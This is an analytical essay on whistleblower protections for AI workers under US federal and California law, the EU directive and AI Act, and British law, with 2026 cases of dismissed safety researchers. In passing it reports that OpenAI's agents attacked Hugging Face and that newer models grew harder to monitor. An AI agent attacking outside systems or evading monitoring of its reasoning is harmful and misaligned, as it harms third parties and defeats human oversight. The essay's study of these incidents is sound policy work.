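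### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Under a federal law, protection would no longer depend on location. On 15 May 2025 Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced S.1792 with five colleagues from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, argued that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public and national security (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

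The text, in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), defines two kinds of "AI violation":

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's cybersecurity would count. The bill protects reports to a supervisor or to another person "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem, so OpenAI could have disputed whether board members qualify. It would not have protected sending a document to three outside researchers.

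The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any employer that develops or uses AI, such as a hospital with a diagnostic system, with no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths. It excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

| | SB 53: violations | SB 53: lawful dangers | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Any employee of a frontier developer | Covered employees only | Current and former employees and contractors |
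| **Subject** | Breaches of SB 53 | Dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, mishandled dangers, security lapses |
| **Outside recipients** | Government and law-enforcement agencies | Attorney General or a federal authority | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| **Press** | No | No | No |

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, following the procedure in an aviation law, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which gives workers only 90 days to file. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury. The bill gives up to six years to bring that lawsuit, or three from when the worker learned the key facts, which could mislead people about how soon they have to file the initial complaint.

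A worker who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. Courts usually subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere from back pay, so an engineer who quickly found a new job would gain little from the doubling.

No contract, including an agreement to go to arbitration first, could waive these rights. The clause in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers that waived retaliation claims would not have blocked claims under such an act. But OpenAI could have given departing employees the clause and a week to sign it. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to forbid employers from impeding or discouraging reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations.

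### Proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes. The most urgent change concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition, and that it would force a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. An employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

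The condition could also leave the first person to notice a danger unprotected. Suppose a tester finds on Monday that a model gives dangerous help with a virus and tells a manager that afternoon. If the manager fires the tester on Tuesday, the tester might have no protection, because the company had not yet had time to respond badly to the danger. Sponsors could defend the wording as giving companies a chance to fix problems before employees go to the government, but Congress could achieve that by asking people to report some dangers internally first. It should delete the condition, or at least apply it only to reports made outside the company.

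**Evaluators.** The bill would stop an evaluation organisation from firing its employees for telling Congress what they saw, but it would not stop the AI developer from cutting off their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone, including an organisation, who has access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement, and would let them go straight to court. This wording may be too broad, since a developer might give thousands of business customers early access under written agreements. Protecting only those who test or audit a system for safety would cover the important cases. That protection would also need its own remedy, because the bill's double back pay would not help an evaluator the developer never employed.

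The bill provides for double back pay but does not define whether pay includes shares. For an engineer earning Anthropic's reported median of $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million if shares count and about $480,000 to $620,000 if they do not. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly, citing *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages.

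An employer could object that the value of shares in a private company is guesswork, and that doubling it would produce enormous awards and pressure companies to settle weak claims. Shares in a listed company are much easier to value. For private companies, Congress could require employers to restore the lost shares and double only the cash, which would fully compensate the worker without anyone having to guess a price.

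Under the proposed amendment, withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation. A worker who supported a credible claim with documents could stay and work in the country for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Someone facing an ordinary redundancy might file a complaint to gain time. Requiring documents reduces that risk but also hurts workers whose evidence is on a company laptop they no longer have. Gitau and colleagues cite the POWER Act as precedent, but that was also only a proposal. Adding immigration to a bipartisan bill could also lose it votes.

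**State law.** The bill's first category covers only violations of federal law, but most of the new rules for AI developers come from the states. An engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal claim unless the breach also involved a mishandled danger or a security lapse. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws to the category. They acknowledge that this brings legal complications, since federal courts would have to interpret state rules that state courts had barely considered. Californians would gain least, because California law already protects these reports. The amendment would do more for an employee in Texas, for example, who works remotely on a model covered by SB 53 and may have no claim under the California Labor Code.

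The bill does not protect workers who go to the press after every official has ignored them. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other routes fail or the danger is urgent, but not the release of classified information. They overstate the novelty of direct public disclosure when they call it unprecedented in American law, because federal employees may already take many concerns to a journalist. The objections to protecting it are the same as those to the fourth principle in *A Right to Warn*, especially that workers could too easily decide that official channels were futile. Requiring workers to report to officials first, except in an emergency, would answer most of these objections.

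Other proposals would bring the bill up to the level of California's law by presuming that action against a worker within 90 days of a report is retaliation, and by allowing injunctions while a case is pending. Fines could far exceed California's, reaching 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million per act. Individuals who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. The fines would worry even a large developer, but the threat of prison seems harder to justify in ordinary cases and could make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had once filed a report.

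### Rewards for AI reports

The SEC pays people for useful information, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does. Gitau and colleagues come closest to proposing such a reward. They suggest that a worker who suffered retaliation could receive future shares early, and they compare this to the SEC's rewards as an incentive to report. Early shares would be closer to compensation, since a worker whose employer did not retaliate would get nothing.

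A true reward scheme for AI would need a source of money. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is exactly $1 million, so a single violation would never qualify under that rule. Even if it did, the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent would pay only $300,000, while the Anthropic engineer dismissed after one year could lose more than $735,000 in unvested shares.

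Larger fines would solve that problem, but a tester who warned of a legal but catastrophic release would still receive nothing. The state could pay from a fixed fund instead, but someone would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that never happened. Protection from dismissal, with full recovery of lost shares, would help more of the people who notice dangers and would give nobody a reason to exaggerate them.

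### Congress and the threat to state law

The federal bill remained a proposal in December 2026. The BillTrack50 record from May lists seven Senate sponsors, four Democrats and three Republicans, but no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The House bill had one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors and had also not moved past committee by February, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. In August, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the proposals. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

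Several federal efforts could weaken SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the U.S. Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would use Congress's power to override state AI laws for three years. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also offered that month to support online safety bills in exchange for an override.

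The Senate talks in the autumn were more ambitious. Rozen reported that negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Stan reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Gold called the talks the most likely route to a law that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). No agreement was publicly known in early December.

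SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so how much of it survived would depend on the wording of the federal law. An override of state rules on AI development could remove the duty to follow a published safety framework and the ban on misleading safety statements. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it. The protection for covered employees who report dangers that break no law might also be lost, unless Congress treated it as employment law and left it in place.

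A federal duty to take reasonable precautions could more than make up for this in California. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so employees there in any job could report a company that had neglected the duty, however many people were at risk. Workers in states with weaker laws would need the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, or something like it, in the same package. If Congress passed only the override, the engineer with the outdated test could lose the state law that makes the conduct she reports illegal, without gaining a federal one. Preserving state whistleblower protections would not fully prevent that, because the duties she accuses the company of breaking would also have to remain in force.

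## Europe: the whistleblower directive, the AI Act and British law

The European Union (EU) whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, which sets duties for AI developers. The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and relies on its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998.

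### Who has protection under the directive

The directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former workers.

The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and organisations that the reporter owns or works for. This could help outside evaluators more than SB 53 or the federal bill would. If an evaluator's employee reports a developer to a regulator, the developer is not allowed to respond by cancelling the evaluator's contract, because the directive lists early termination of a contract for services as retaliation. An evaluator working without a contract would have a harder case, because it would have to argue that losing access to the next model was unfair treatment or a loss of business.

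Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of a law that the directive covers. A breach can be an unlawful act, or one that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. For example, an employee could report a developer for arranging its training records to make a model appear just below a legal threshold, even if every entry was accurate. The directive also covers attempts to conceal breaches, and breaches that are very likely to happen.

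### Internal, external and public reports

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's 30-person subsidiary in Dublin might not need one, although its staff would still have protection. The channel must be open to employees, but the company can decide whether contractors and former staff may use it.

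The company must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. National authorities have similar deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Ganz and Koch recommend such deadlines to American legislators, because people who expect no response tend not to report. A three-month wait for feedback would still be too long for the engineer with nine days until a release.

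Workers do not have to report internally first. Member states must encourage them to do so where the company can deal with the breach and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but someone who goes straight to an authority has the same protection.

A worker can also go public, including to the press, in any of these situations:

- They have reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
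- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or has little chance of working, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

An engineer who reasonably believed that her employer was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, in breach of the AI Act, could probably go to a journalist immediately, because publication can't be undone. Her case would be weaker if the model ran only on the company's servers.

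These rules resemble the fourth principle in *A Right to Warn*, but they set a deadline and a test of appropriate action where the principle uses the undefined word "failed". The test does not settle what happens when an authority investigates on time and the reporter disagrees with its conclusion.

### Proof and confidentiality

A worker in the EU has less to prove than one in the United States. If she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The engineer in the earlier example, whose employer dismissed her six weeks after she emailed her manager, would not have to show that her email contributed to the dismissal. The presumption also has no 90-day limit, so an employer cannot avoid it by waiting to retaliate.

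Reporting under the directive does not violate a confidentiality agreement, and the reporter is not liable for defamation, copyright infringement or disclosing trade secrets. These protections apply only if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Someone who commits a separate crime to obtain the information, such as breaking into a computer, can still be prosecuted for it.

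This immunity, unlike the American one for trade secrets, covers public disclosures that meet the conditions above. The necessity requirement limits what people can publish and would seldom allow them to disclose model weights.

Workers cannot sign away any of these rights, even by agreeing in advance to private arbitration. The clause in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers that waived retaliation claims would therefore not have blocked a claim under the directive. Member states must also penalise anyone who obstructs a report, retaliates, reveals a reporter's identity or knowingly reports false information.

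### How evenly member states apply it

The directive sets minimum rules, which each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. Many were late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany, which had to pay €34 million.

Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive and the AI Act, report that every member state had formally adopted a law implementing the directive by July 2025, but that the European Commission had not yet confirmed that the laws met its standards. A 2024 Commission report found that several states needed to improve the range of subjects their laws covered and their measures against retaliation.

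States may decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. According to Koivula and Koch, states have also implemented the right to go public differently, often restricting it to a last resort. Practical help varies too. Belgium has a public institute that offers whistleblowers psychological, legal and financial support. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated anyone to receive reports about AI when the guide was written.

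### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. As passed in 2024, the act set a general start date of 2 August 2026, which applied to Article 87.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed some of the act's other duties. It left Article 87 and the general start date alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The resulting timetable is:

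| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans on specific practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Article 87, and fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

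The postponement matters to whistleblowers because they can only report breaches of duties that are in force. An employee who finds that a recruitment system lacks the safeguards the act requires for high-risk AI may have no breach to report until late 2027, unless the system breaks another law, such as one on data protection. The duties for frontier models already apply.

National laws may also lag behind Article 87. The directive's annex lists the EU laws it covers, and the AI Act did not amend that list to include itself. If a member state just copied the annex, an employer could argue that the national statute does not cover the AI Act. An employee could reply that the act is an EU regulation, which applies without national legislation. The employee could also argue, as AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) does, that the act is a product safety law, so the directive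 already covered it. Both replies are reasonable, but a worker deciding whether to risk a job would be better off with a clear national law.

### Breaches, and dangers that breach nothing

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

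These duties are broad enough to make many dangerous releases unlawful. A tester who finds that a model gives effective help with biological weapons could report that the company failed to mitigate the risk. The engineer with the outdated test could report that the company had not properly assessed the version it was about to release. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a reportable breach, so a memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's might qualify if it concerned a model the act covers.

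A worker may lack protection when a company has done what the act requires but the worker still considers the result too dangerous. Suppose the company assessed the biological risk carefully and added strong safeguards, but a tester thinks the remaining risk is too high. To be protected, the tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that the safeguards were poor enough to breach the duty or defeat its purpose. Under New York's law, the tester would need only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger.

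Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether workers would be protected for reporting risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. This is a serious weakness, because employees may be the only people who know the model exists.

Officials can act on some dangers even when nobody has broken the rules. Under Article 82, a national authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers people. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. A regulator could therefore use a worker's warning about a lawful danger, but the worker would have no claim if the employer retaliated. The EU could fix this by extending Article 87 to anyone who reports a danger these officials can address.

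### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office opened its whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can report in any official EU language and attach documents.

Whistleblowers do not have to give their names. Each one gets a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions anonymously. AIWI says that three designated staff members receive all the reports and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

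*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists the AI Office's deadlines for handling reports. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The office can follow up a report by:

- demanding documents from the provider;
- testing the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary;
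- requesting measures to reduce a serious systemic risk;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model in the EU.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The office gained these powers only in August 2026, so it had limited means to pursue reports made during the channel's first eight months.

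People who report directly to an EU body have the same protection under the directive as those who go to a national authority. However, the channel also accepts reports that the directive does not cover. AIWI quotes an invitation to report any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they breach the act. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may have to rely on confidentiality alone.

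An insider who wants anonymity has to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the office has two other routes, a general complaints tool and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. Both require the complainant's name.

AIWI calls the framework promising but says that it cannot verify the protections in practice. AIWI also advised on the channel's policies, so its favourable review is not fully independent. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not released any figures on the channel's use by early December 2026. Useful figures would include the number of reports and how often a report led the office to request documents or test a model.

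### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they comply with the act's duties for general-purpose models. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The chapter gives several examples of what this looks like:

- The company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
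- It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.
- Anonymous surveys show that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports.

The example about retaliation covers information about risks, whether or not anyone has breached a duty, so it would include the tester who considers a lawful release too dangerous. But these are examples of good practice rather than separate obligations, and a company could point to some of them while neglecting others. An employee who suffered retaliation would also struggle to sue over a voluntary code, although the AI Office could consider the company's conduct when judging whether it had kept its commitments.

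By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Mistral, xAI and Google DeepMind have not published their policies despite these signatures. A company could comply with the code by showing its policy only to staff.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act added whistleblower protection to Britain's general employment law. Workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of the following:

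- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list.

The category for health and safety covers the tester whom EU law may leave out. It requires no breach of law and no minimum number of potential victims, and it applies to workers in any job. The danger or breach can also be abroad, and the law breached can be foreign. A researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London could therefore be protected for reporting a danger at a Californian data centre or a breach of the EU's AI Act.

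A warning about a low-probability catastrophe may not be protected, because a future danger must be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read that word as meaning at least probable. An employer could use this against a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in five. The researcher could answer that people are in danger as soon as they face a serious risk, even if the harm is improbable. That seems the better reading, since a building with a one-in-five chance of collapsing endangers the people inside, but a tribunal might not accept it for a disputed forecast about AI.

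The conditions for protection become stricter as workers disclose information more widely. Workers qualify most easily when they tell their employer or a lawyer. They can also tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, if they reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. In 2025 the list included the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Health and Safety Executive for dangers to the public from work activities, and members of Parliament. It had no entry specifically for AI, and it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

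A researcher who went to the institute would therefore have to meet the same stricter conditions as one who went to a journalist. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain. The worker must usually also have raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person first, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply to an exceptionally serious failure, which could include the imminent release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

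Ministers can amend the list without a new act of Parliament. Adding the AI Security Institute would be the simplest improvement for AI workers, because it has the technical staff to judge their evidence. But the institute is not a regulator, so it would also need a way to pass urgent cases to someone with the power to act.

Under British law, an agreement is void to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. Compensation for dismissal has no upper limit, which is valuable to someone who has lost shares. A worker who applies within seven days of losing the job can also ask a tribunal to continue their pay until the full hearing. But the dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the main reason for it. This standard is much harder for the worker than the American contributing-factor test or the EU's presumption of retaliation.

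Most British employers also have no legal duty to run a whistleblowing channel or answer reports by a deadline. In 2022 Baroness Kramer introduced a bill in the House of Lords to replace the 1998 act and create an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect people who report, but the bill did not become law. Such an office would help AI workers most if it could make developers answer a safety report before a release.

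### Staff in California

The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An employee in San Francisco whose company sells models in Europe can report a breach through the AI Office's channel, but AIWI warns that this employee would not have the EU's protection against retaliation.

According to Koivula and Koch, protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, regardless of citizenship. They think protection covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. An American developer's engineer in Paris would qualify, but a colleague in San Francisco with an ordinary Californian contract would not. British courts similarly look for a strong connection between the job and Great Britain, which the San Francisco colleague would also normally lack.

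American law fills only part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports of breaches of federal, state and local law, so reporting a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. The same conduct may also violate SB 53, for example if a developer publishes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the AI Office is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority, so a covered employee who told only the AI Office about a danger that broke no law would not meet SB 53's conditions.

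AIWI suggests that some American insiders could gain protection through the SEC if the company had materially misled its shareholders. They would have to report to the SEC separately, because telling the AI Office would not count.

Sending documents to the AI Office carries a further risk for people in the US, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not mention foreign officials. An engineer in California who attached confidential test logs to a report could be sued, while a colleague in Paris who sent the same logs would be able to have the suit dismissed.

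## 2026: dismissals, resignations and outside evaluators

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode", and Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

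Discrimination rules apply to a safety executive like anyone else, and an employer that ignored a genuine complaint from her colleague would be failing him. But an accusation made soon after she raised an unwelcome objection can also be a pretext, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

If she sued under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children online. Believing the product was unwise would not be enough. If she met that test, the timing would help her, because California presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. OpenAI could respond with a documented complaint against her that predated her objection. A complaint that surfaced only afterwards would be less persuasive to a court, though it might still be true.

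Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That is a fair description of what outsiders can establish, but it is a little too pessimistic about the courts, where a worker can demand the company's records and only has to show that the report played some part in the dismissal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon resigned partly because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

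Coxon later repeated the warning in testimony, and news coverage used the word "whistleblower". The label fits loosely, because warning about where a whole industry is heading is closer to resigning in protest than to reporting a specific wrong. But any part of the testimony that described particular practices at Anthropic would count as whistleblowing.

Anthropic's safety policy bars agreements that stop former staff from raising safety concerns in public, so Coxon should not have faced the choice that OpenAI gave Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. Some people who stayed at Anthropic also spoke bluntly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Anthropic evidently tolerates general warnings from at least one senior employee, but this is weaker evidence of how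 it would treat someone who disclosed a particular failure.

NPR reports that lawmakers noticed the resignation. Its effect on legislation is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face breach, which had alarmed many of the same people two months earlier. The Senate talks on AI safety stalled before the end of September. The whistleblower bill already had a possible route to a vote, since Senators Grassley and Coons had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Coxon's warning may have made such proposals easier to argue for, but it had not led to any federal law by early December.

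### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, in the week of 28 September. The exact day is not public. The main statements came over the following month:

- **1 October:** The Wall Street Journal broke the news. OpenAI told it that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".
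- **7 October:** A research leader at OpenAI sent staff a memo denying that the company had punished anyone for speaking out.
- **8 October:** The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and each posted a personal account on X.
- **9 October:** OpenAI defended the dismissals publicly and called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust".
- **29 October:** Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for an explanation.

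The researchers gave their account in the letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in their posts. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no examples and nothing in writing |
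| **Balesni** | Helped investigate the breach and worked on safety commitments between companies | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| **Wang** | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake |

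Balesni worked on "monitorability", which here means that people can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and notice if something is wrong. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could follow. Korbak and colleagues write that he pursued this agreement in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work.

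Wang says she had asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox once she no longer needed it, but that it did not. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own.

The three also deny leaking a story to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They argue that the article undermined their attempts to reach an agreement between companies. That gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked it, but doesn't prove that they didn't. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI ever put this allegation to them.

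OpenAI gave broader reasons for the dismissals than the researchers say they were told. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In the memo, the research leader praised their contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said that it agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

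### The evidence each side has published

Neither side has published much that an outsider could check. The researchers have given detailed first-hand accounts but have not published the emails that might confirm them, such as Wang's request to IT or the messages in which Balesni kept his managers informed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

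OpenAI could name the rules it says the researchers broke, even if it has decent reasons to say little else. A company may expect a lawsuit or want to spare former employees further embarrassment, and it cannot describe a secret in detail without revealing it.

If Korbak's account is right, the process also fell short of ISO 37002, which recommends fair treatment for people accused of wrongdoing. That should include telling them the allegation and hearing their answer. Korbak says he received no details of what he had said to METR, or when, before a security guard walked him out. OpenAI describes its investigation as thorough. Both accounts could be true if investigators examined the records carefully but never asked him to explain them.

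Two press reports somewhat favour OpenAI. On 1 October Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to keep secret even from an evaluator. According to a report later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this finding and notes that Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

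The Signal report is less damaging than it sounds. OpenAI had let Redwood and METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face breach, so some contact was to be expected, and many people who work on security use disappearing messages out of habit. Still, an employer investigating a breach of confidence has good reason to object when staff discuss company business in messages that leave no record. The disappearing messages may also have included evidence that would have cleared the researchers. It is unclear how OpenAI got access to personal phones and whether the three agreed to it.

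They say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. This can hardly be literally true of Korbak, whose job was to help METR understand non-public records. He presumably means that he shared nothing without permission, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had authorised.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but members of Congress writing on their own cannot compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

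### Whether the researchers could claim retaliation

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave an initial legal opinion before the researchers had commented publicly. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that the law protects Californian whistleblowers who tell the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

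In their published accounts, the researchers describe cooperating with outsiders but not telling anyone that OpenAI had broken a law. A retaliation claim requires a protected report, however weak the company's stated reasons may be.

The statements most likely to be protected are ones they may have made internally. Korbak studied why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni discussed monitorability with executives and board members. If either told a superior that OpenAI was departing from its published safety framework, section 1102.5 would protect the report, provided he had reasonable cause to believe it, because SB 53 makes such a departure illegal for a large developer. Both men are probably also "covered employees" under SB 53, which would let them report a catastrophic danger even if no law had been broken. Neither has said publicly that he made such a report.

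Wang's position is harder because the only report she describes is that she had opened an executive's email by mistake and still had access she should not have had. That is a complaint about slow IT support. She may have raised other concerns that she hasn't described.

All three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects a public post.

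The report must go to a protected recipient, such as a manager, an executive or the state's Attorney General. METR and Redwood do not qualify because they are private organisations. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, but this did not make METR a public agency or a colleague with power to correct the problem. The proposed federal act might not cover reports to evaluators either, because it protects reports to someone "working for the employer", and evaluators are useful because they are independent of the employer.

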